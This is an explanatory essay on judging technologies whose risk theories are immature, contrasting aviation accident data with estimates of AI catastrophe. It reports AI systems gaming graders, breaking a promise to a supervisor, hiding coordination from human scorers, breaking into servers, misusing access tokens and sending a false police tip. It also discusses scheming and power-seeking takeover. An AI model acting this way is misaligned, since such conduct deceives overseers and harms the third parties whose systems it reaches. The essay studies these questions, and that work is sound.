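# Deciding about technologies whose dangers are poorly understood, and the case of advanced AI

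## What does it mean for a theory of a technology's dangers to be immature?

People often have to decide what to do about a technology before they understand how it could harm them. Whether they should build it, restrict it or wait depends partly on how well founded their estimates of the harm are. A *risk theory* is an account of how a technology causes harm that people can use to estimate the harm's likelihood and size. It is *mature* when its mechanisms are explicit, people have tested it against real failures, and qualified people who use it reach similar estimates. It is immature to the extent that it falls short of these conditions. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject pressing in recent years, but economists were writing about the underlying problem a century ago.

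Passenger aviation has a mature risk theory. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, counts accidents every year and sorts them by type. IATA (2026) reported 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The most common types in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions (in which an aircraft leaves the runway) and ground damage. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, requires states to investigate accidents on their territory.

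No comparable record of failures exists for *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, because nobody has built such a system. The failure that people fear most is an irreversible disaster on the scale of human extinction, and no record of those could ever build up because it could happen only once. A person's *catastrophe probability* for AI, often called "p(doom)", is a *credence*, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. That credence has to come from argument, analogy and experiments on weaker systems.

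### Tests of maturity

Five things help place a theory between these extremes: stated mechanisms, a record of successful predictions, data on failures, agreement among experts, and known limits on where the theory applies.

A mechanism is a chain of causes that someone could check link by link. For example, an aircraft runs off a runway and hits a rigid structure, killing passengers who would probably have survived otherwise. IATA describes several such events. Because the chain is explicit, engineers can identify a remedy (putting only breakable structures near runways), and investigators can find out whether the chain occurred in a given crash.

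Prediction is a harder test, because a plausible mechanism can still lead to wrong expectations. Aviation passes a simple version of this test. There were seven fatal accidents among 37.9 million flights in 2024, so someone who assumed the same rate would have expected about seven in 2025, and there were eight. This tests whether the rate is steady more than whether anyone understands crashes. A theory earns more trust when people use it to correctly predict the effects of a change, such as a new cockpit design or a new kind of runway.

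Even aviation's data on failures are incomplete. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations. Regional figures ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Maturity is therefore a matter of degree, and the same technology can be better understood in one place than in another.

In some fields, experts disagree widely despite having refined methods and plenty of data. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Stirling (2010) points out in *Keep it complex* that this is one of the most sophisticated fields for quantitative comparison of risks, and that many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. Yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the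 technologies.

IATA's accident figures have stated limits: they cover commercial flights by aircraft of at least 5,700 kilograms and exclude test flights and executive jets. They can also become outdated as conditions change, which is harder to notice. Reports of false satellite-navigation signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and an accident rate from years with little such interference may be a poor guide to years with a lot of it.

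The risk researcher Terje Aven uses a similar list in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (2019). Aven judges the strength of the knowledge behind a probability by how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, how far experts from different schools agree, how well people understand the phenomena, and how thoroughly they have examined the knowledge itself. Experts with the same training can agree because they share a mistake, so agreement across schools matters. Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K. A probability below one in ten million is not very reassuring if it holds only under an assumption that nobody has checked. So Aven counts a food as safe only if the probability of harm is small and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong.

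Some analysts go further and score the strength of knowledge. The "pedigree matrix" in *Towards a Synthesis* rates a piece of knowledge from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria. For empirical basis, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, a small sample scores 3, and modelled or derived data score 2. An airliner accident rate scores 4 on this criterion, while an estimate for a disaster that has never happened cannot score above 2, however able the people who made it. How to use such a score is less settled. *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects* (Thekdi and Aven, 2025) describes several divergent approaches to characterising risk, many of which consider the strength of knowledge as well as probability.

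### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Most later schemes start from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is so unusual that no such group exists.

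*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* illustrates this with several examples. We can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die, and we can get the chance that a building burns down from fire records. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat the loss as a fixed cost. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has only an estimate, because nobody can collect enough similar cases. Knight did not think the boundary was sharp, because no two burning buildings are exactly alike and almost no decision is completely unlike all others.

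Knight's distinction concerns what people know about probabilities. Stirling adds the question of what they know about the outcomes themselves, which gives four conditions:

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about which options, benefits or harms to consider. A regulator who asks whether a chemical is safe and one who asks whether it is worse than the chemical now in use can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Ignorance is not knowing what one does not know. Halogenated hydrocarbons, the family of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, had seemed inert and benign. Their early assessors left ozone loss off their list of possible harms, rather than giving it too low a probability. Stirling also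 observes that dissenters sometimes warned early of such harms, so a committee may be ignorant of something that a person outside it already suspects.

*Deep uncertainty* is a term from policy analysis, later and broader than Knight's "uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) applies it where the people concerned do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) also includes doubt or disagreement about which actions are available and about the value of the outcomes. Such conditions are most likely in novel or complex problems, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a document on the European Food Safety Authority's methods.

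Helgeson's picture of an ordinary decision helps show how these conditions differ. Decision theorists draw a table with a row for each possible act, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in every cell. For a bet on roulette, the columns are the slots where the ball can land, and each has a known probability. Under Knight's uncertainty, we know the columns but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, some columns are missing, and nobody knows which ones.

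### Three meanings of "high variance"

Arguments about poorly understood technologies often appeal to "high variance", and the phrase covers three different things.

Calling a theory of a technology's dangers immature can mean that outcomes vary widely. Deaths on board airliners rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for over 77% of the 2025 total. People still understand the accident rate well. Most of the increase was due to chance, and a better estimate of the rate would not remove that variation.

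Immaturity can also mean a wide spread within one person's estimate. Someone may answer "10%" and add that they wouldn't be very surprised if the true figure were 1% or 40%. Knight held that business people form an estimate and then separately judge how far to trust it, and that their actions depend as much on that trust as on the estimate itself.

Or the speaker may mean that experts disagree, though each may be quite sure. Stirling found this kind of disagreement among the energy studies. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct. If three experts in ten expect a disaster, it does not follow that the probability of disaster is 30%. PBL also allows averaging experts' figures for a quantity within a model, but not averaging models that have no common measure.

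One of these meanings can apply without the others. A fair coin has as wide a spread of outcomes as any yes/no event can have, yet nobody doubts or disputes the 50% probability. In debates about AI, it can be hard to tell which meaning a speaker has in mind. In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a LessWrong discussion that began with a George Eliot chapter about machines displacing humanity, one commenter argued that people should be "highly uncertain" about whether something smarter than humans would successfully act against human interests, and should "view this as high variance". That could mean that the possible futures vary widely, that nobody can estimate the probability precisely, or both. The same commenter thought that general arguments could justify a catastrophe probability above 5% but not one above 50%. Another participant accepted that it takes little evidence to call advanced AI risky,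 but said that the claim that doom is likely "demands much stronger evidence".

### How much of the spread could learning remove?

A standard result in probability theory, the law of total variance, separates chance from doubt about which theory is right. Let X be the quantity of interest and M the true model, meaning whichever of the candidate theories is correct. Variance, written Var, is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own average, and E stands for "the average of". Then:

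Var(X) = E[Var(X|M)] + Var(E[X|M])

The term E[Var(X|M)] is the spread that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the true model. The term Var(E[X|M]), the *between-model variance*, measures how far the models' predictions lie from one another. This part of the spread comes from not knowing which theory is right, and learning could remove it.

Suppose a disaster has a 10% probability of happening, and let X be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A yes/no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If everyone is certain of a single model that gives 10%, all of this variance comes from chance and none from differences between models.

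Now suppose two models are equally likely to be right. The disaster is impossible under one and has a 20% probability under the other, so its overall probability is still 10%. The variance is 0 under the first model and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the second, so chance contributes their average, 0.08. Each model's prediction differs from the overall probability by 0.1, so the between-model variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The total is again 0.09, because the variance of a yes/no event depends only on its overall probability.

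| State of knowledge | Overall probability | Chance | Between-model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is certainly 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The rate is 0% or 20%, equally likely | 10% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Disaster is certain (credence 10%) or impossible (credence 90%) | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The variance of 0.01 is in squared units, and its square root is 0.1, or ten percentage points. Learning the true model would change the probability by that much, from 10% to either 0% or 20%. Someone already certain that the rate is 10% has no uncertainty of this kind to resolve.

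This kind of immaturity doesn't change the overall probability of disaster, but it does change how much there is to learn. Suppose the disaster were small enough to survive and the technology went through ten independent trials without one. A person who began with the two models would then put the probability at about 2%, while a person certain of the 10% rate would still say 10%. Nobody can run such a series when the disaster is irreversible, so evidence about which model is right has to come from elsewhere, and its value depends on how hard it is to get.

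Knight had noticed the first half of this. He wrote that for someone facing one isolated case, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether anyone can measure the odds. People who must bet now, and only once, at 10% should accept the same odds whichever row of the table describes them. Knight thought that intelligent people rarely treat a decision as wholly isolated, except where someone's whole fortune or life is at stake, and a technology that might cause extinction is plainly such a case. But the difference between risk and uncertainty does matter once people can delay the bet and learn more.

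A bare "10%" also doesn't show which row applies. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, call such a figure a composite probability and object that it hides the difference between a known rate and a doubtful one. Their example of a fuller statement, from the study of animal populations, is "we are 90% certain that the risk of extinction is less than 5%". However, the arithmetic needs a complete list of models with a credence for each. Under ignorance the list has gaps, so the between-model variance that an analyst calculates may be badly wrong. The headline figure also stays the same only if doubt spreads the models evenly around the old average, and it is disputed whether poor understanding should push that average up or down.

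One view is that serious concern about catastrophe from advanced AI requires a well-developed theory of how the catastrophe would happen, and that without one, a high probability of catastrophe is not adequately supported. The other is that a wide range of possible outcomes, some irreversible, is reason enough for concern even while the theory is immature.

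## How mature is the theory of AI's dangers?

Both views assume that the theory of AI's dangers is immature. In late 2026, some parts of it were immature, but others were much less so. Researchers could measure behaviour that theorists had only described a few years before, and developers had begun to publish records of real failures. Yet estimates of the probability of catastrophe still ranged from almost zero to almost one.

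### How far apart are the experts?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. In one question, it asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

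The spread of answers matters more here than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 25th percentile answer was 1%, the 75th percentile was 25%, and the highest was 100%. Hanania takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

Some of the disagreement comes from who answers the surveys. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably has too few staff from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues it drew on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

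Survey answers also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. If a small change in wording can move the date by 56 years, few respondents can be basing their answers on a shared theory.

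Similar percentages can also refer to different events. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 surveyed experts gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities. This is close to the 18.3% above, but it measures the chance of a different event, defined as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known individuals, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) through 20% (Yoshua Bengio) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that they define "doom" differently. It lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for extreme danger, puts him above 50%. The higher figure is Hinton's own assessment before allowing for colleagues who worry less.

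People who work on AI safety are often more worried than the median researcher, but they also disagree with each other. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*.

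Some experts decline to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a survey that reports only a median leaves them out. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put the probability at 60–80%, while others called the evidence very weak. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes another group who thought too little was known for any estimate.

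Researchers also disagree about how AI would cause harm. In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews, 37.9% named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% named effects on the economy and institutions, and fewer chose systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. So people who give the same probability of catastrophe may be worried about different things, and evidence that reassures one of them may not reassure another.

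The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why estimates differ so much. Its 2022 tournament brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. Seven participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. The middle 90% of the remaining estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

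The institute then recruited 22 people for a closer study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Half were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, arguing and forecasting together. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

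The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow their disagreement by only about one percentage point, out of roughly 20. The two groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. With a mature theory, they could have named an observation that would settle most of the dispute.

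### What the theory predicted

In *reinforcement learning*, the source of much recent progress in AI, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the grader checks only the final answer, training strengthens successful cheating as much as honest work, as Hindustan Times explains. Theorists expected that a model trained this way might pursue the grader's approval instead of what its makers wanted ("reward-seeking"), or might behave well in tests to protect some other aim ("scheming"). Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* traces this distinction to work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, and reports that signs of motives like reward-seeking have started to appear.

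Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that wants approval and a model that wants to do the task properly act alike whenever the grader rewards proper work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer one style of computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. Writing f for the first style, their measure was:

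Grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the leadership opposes it) − (rate of f when the grader opposes f and the leadership prefers it)

If the first copy used style f in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so a style's mention in the documents cannot by itself explain the gap. Other versions of the test contrast the grader with users or with a fictional European regulation.

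The team applied this to successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small and changed relatively little. The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, heavily in the late stage and much less in the early stage.

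Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its graders, the gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. But the main result comes from a single run without safety training, so it is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do than of how released models behave. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else, and theories of catastrophe treat the two very differently.

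Events outside such experiments fit the prediction that AI systems will deceive the people testing them. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, for example, were not designed to bring out coordination or concealment. But in June 2026 about 1,200 AI agents taking the tests began leaving messages for one another in the names of empty folders. They worked out how the system generated the answers to their tasks, then spent days building a way to hide that from human scorers, according to Hindustan Times. In July, agents in the same tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

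Theorists have begun to express such expectations mathematically. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that scores well without it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that suits only one kind is practised on about one task in a thousand, but working out what the grader rewards can help on every task.

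The toy model has two main inputs: how likely the AI is to reason about reward before this training starts, and how varied the training is. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate by the end. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The model's weakest point is the starting probability, which is hard to measure in a real system because an AI can act on beliefs about its grader without ever mentioning them. Even so, experiments could refute a prediction of this form, and earlier writing on the subject seldom made such testable predictions.

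Theory has done worse at predicting how bad habits spread from one situation to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found, to their surprise, that it became generally malicious. Its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on graded work but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the ordinary version did. The researchers could get it to misbehave more widely by telling it they would grade it and making a grader visible.

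The second result fits well with reward-seeking, but the first does not. Nobody had a theory that predicted which kind of training would corrupt a model everywhere and which would do so only when the model expected a grade. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments, and began from the premise that a principled understanding of how goals generalise was still missing. That gap is serious because any forecast about superintelligence has to extend conclusions from situations that people can test to ones that they can't.

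### How good are forecasts of capability?

The danger also depends on how quickly AI gains new abilities, and people have made forecasts of this that can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, which was a higher forecast than most. Models reached 94% by September. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had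 solved hundreds of other important open problems.

AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than the boldest scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own organisation's scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. According to Naam, internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the popular charts imply. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on total employment and economic output so far.

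Todd's scoring shows that superforecasters misjudged AI capability, but not that they are wrong about its danger. Anyone who gave catastrophe a low probability because they expected slow progress has reason to raise it. But someone may think that very capable AI will arrive soon and be fairly safe, and none of the forecasts Todd scored tests that belief.

### What can small failures show about large ones?

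In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish its task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server, and used it to run commands and complete the calculation. Another took access tokens from the settings of a local government's online map and used them to reach data that the public must pay for. A third, practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thought this model was producing example text, not trying to deceive anyone.

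Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the company's judgement that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police system had marked the tip as spam. But the model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28, ten weeks later, even though the company had strong reason to look.

Such incidents can show that a step in a feared chain of events does happen. It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as it was before 2026, that a commercial model would exploit a stranger's server just to finish a calculation. The incidents can also expose weaknesses in monitoring, which developers can then fix.

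They are much less useful for estimating a rate. An airline accident rate requires a count of flights as well as accidents, and for AI it is unclear what to count. In an earlier search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of model activity and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is roughly one per 120 million transcripts, but the figure means little. All four cases arose in tests built by the same outside partner, in which the models were told they were in a simulation but had been connected to the internet by mistake. The rate among tests with that mistake must be far higher, and most of the other transcripts may have offered no opportunity to reach the internet.

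It is harder still to infer the risk of an irreversible disaster from minor incidents such as a false police tip. Aviation investigators also learn from minor events, but they have enough crashes to work out which events tend to precede them. AI has not yet caused an irreversible disaster, so researchers cannot make the same comparison. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give one reason to think that harm could grow abruptly. Many services rely on the same underlying model, so a single defect can appear in all of them at once, and failures can spread through connected systems such as power and telecommunications. This mechanism is plausible and has precedents in other networks, but nobody has used it to calculate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when the number of small incidents doubles.

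The record should at least improve. Ghaffary reports that after the October disclosure, the US government said it would require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. That is a first step towards a duty to investigate, which airlines have long had.

### Putting numbers on the whole chain

*Physics of RL* covers only one part of the path from present AI to catastrophe. The best-known attempt to put numbers on the whole path is an older paper, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

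| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
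| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The probabilities are judgements rather than measurements, but listing them separately lets critics say exactly where they disagree.

Dividing the argument into steps also helps to show where evidence has accumulated. The first two steps look much safer to assume than they did in 2021, because AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected and companies now spend so much on it. Treating both as certain, and leaving the other steps unchanged, would raise Carlsmith's original total from 5% to about 10%. Experiments on reward-seeking and records of unintended actions make the mechanism in the third and fourth steps more credible, though present systems are far weaker than the ones Carlsmith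 had in mind and have caused nowhere near $1 trillion of damage.

The fifth step is the weakest. It depends on how capable AI systems are compared with the people trying to stop them, how many systems fail together, and whether early disasters prompt an effective response. No experiment has tested these things at the relevant scale. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 4% would cut the total tenfold, and no data could show that the lower figure was wrong.

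Developers have started writing narrower arguments about particular models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It does not cover threats in which people intend the harm. Such arguments are easier to check than arguments about all future AI, because outsiders can test the models, but they go out of date when the next model arrives.

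The theory of how reinforcement learning distorts a model's behaviour is therefore maturing quickly. It has an explicit mechanism, a measurement that passed its validation checks, some successful predictions and failures to learn from. The theory of how learned aims carry over to new situations has plenty of data, but results still surprise researchers. The account of how misbehaviour becomes an irreversible catastrophe is still mostly argument, and estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend on it more than on the other two.

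## Does poor understanding make a danger more or less likely?

Some people take ignorance of how misbehaving AI could lead to catastrophe as a reason to worry less, and others take it as a reason to worry more. Ignorance can change the danger itself, because people who don't understand a technology may be unable to build it, or unable to control it. It can also change what a reasonable person should believe about the danger, even if the danger stays the same.

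### Are all distant scenarios equally speculative?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued against making extinction from AI a major concern, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody who saw the first printing presses, or the first use of fossil fuels, had much idea of what would follow, and Cowen thinks AI's long-term results are just as hard to foresee. His argument runs roughly like this:

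1. Nobody can predict the medium- or long-term results of a radical new technology.
2. So every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything holds together, so people who reason about the future at length talk themselves into pessimism.
4. The long period of safety and slow technological change that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so holding AI back would not preserve it.
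5. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other threats to humanity's survival.
6. Therefore society should go ahead with AI.

Cowen still supports work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He defines the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He considers three missing premises that might justify this inference and rejects them all.

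One argument is that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume AI won't unless we have strong evidence that it will. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching. The fact that no starship has ever killed everyone would not be reassuring, because none has ever come. For AI, the historical rate depends on which past events we count. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a rate near 0%. About a dozen times, a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by Alexander's account the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second comparison is shaky, because a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it in the ordinary sense. But Alexander only needs it to show that the rate depends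 on which comparison we choose.

We also can't estimate the probability of extinction by counting possible outcomes, because the outcomes aren't equally likely or equally specific. If extinction is one of perhaps a hundred outcomes, this method gives it a probability of about 1%. Anyone could reduce that figure by inventing more harmless outcomes, such as the aliens being missionaries, scientists, or traders who need uranium.

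The last is that we should treat an unproven danger as having zero probability. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question. He puts his own probability of extinction from AI at 33% and challenges Cowen to name a figure, since a "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a flaw similar to that of the counting argument. He holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, but complete ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies 1%. In the starship case, the rule would give 50% each to "it will kill everyone", "it will trade peacefully and leave" and "it will pass by without contact". That adds up to 150%, but at most one of these statements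 can be true, so the total can't exceed 100%.

### What survives of Cowen's point?

Cowen is right about particular scenarios. A detailed story needs many things to be true at once, and each added detail can only lower its probability. A prediction that an AI will kill humanity with a specific virus in a specific year deserves very little credence. Matthew Barnett, a critic of high estimates of AI risk, similarly pictures the future as "a cloud of uncertainty" and thinks that detailed long-range scenarios give a false impression of confidence.

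However, many different scenarios could end in extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, each a distant possibility with a probability of 0.1%. If ten of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 1%, and if 300 do, it is 30%. Cowen's second premise is true in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine how likely extinction is.

The main disagreement is about what share of possible futures end badly. Someone who worries about AI may think the share is large almost regardless of the details, because most of the aims that systems more capable than people might have would leave little room for humans once those systems controlled the world's resources. Cowen's reason for thinking the share is small is the record of earlier technologies. He would choose the printing press again despite the wars that followed it, and he expects the good from AI to considerably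 outweigh the bad.

That expectation is itself a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with his first premise. A commenter on a later post reads the argument more charitably, as saying that our civilisation has done well by being optimistic about what it can't predict and should carry on. This is a better argument than the fallacy Alexander attacks, but it relies on how often such optimism has worked in the past, so it holds only if AI resembles printing and fire more than the arrival of a more intelligent species. The historical record also couldn't include our own extinction, however large the past risks were, because only survivors can compile it.

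There is a little evidence on the third premise, that arguing about the future makes people more pessimistic. When the Forecasting Research Institute had concerned and sceptical forecasters argue for weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell slightly. But that group was arguing with sceptics, and Cowen's description may fit better when worried people talk mainly to each other.

His fourth and fifth premises concern what we would gain or lose by holding back. They could justify going ahead even if the danger were considerable, but they don't show that it is small. In a podcast with the economist Russ Roberts (Cowen, 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*), he put the burden of proof on those who warn of disaster, arguing that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

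### Possible or probable?

Barnett takes a similar view of the burden of proof, and defended it in the comments on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a May 2025 post by David Gross. Gross had found a George Eliot chapter whose narrator imagines machines that learn to repair and reproduce themselves until natural selection drives people "altogether out of the field". Barnett argued that if a Victorian novelist could arrive at this fear, it cannot depend much on technical facts about *deep learning*, the method behind today's AI, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers on data. In his view, people probably think disaster is likely for some more abstract reason.

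Barnett held that calling doom likely takes much stronger evidence than calling AI risky. In his view, an argument simple enough to have been made in 1879 can show that AI might be disastrous, but not that it probably will be. Similar arguments can show that contact with aliens or large-scale human cloning might be disastrous.

His main opponent in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, the commenter who used the phrase "high variance", replied that it is unreasonable to start with a very low probability of disaster, and that evidence about present systems should then move the starting estimate up or down. The commenter guessed that most reasonable people with low estimates had started at 5% or more and adjusted downwards, often too confidently.

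How strong the evidence has to be depends on where a person starts. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in response to evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

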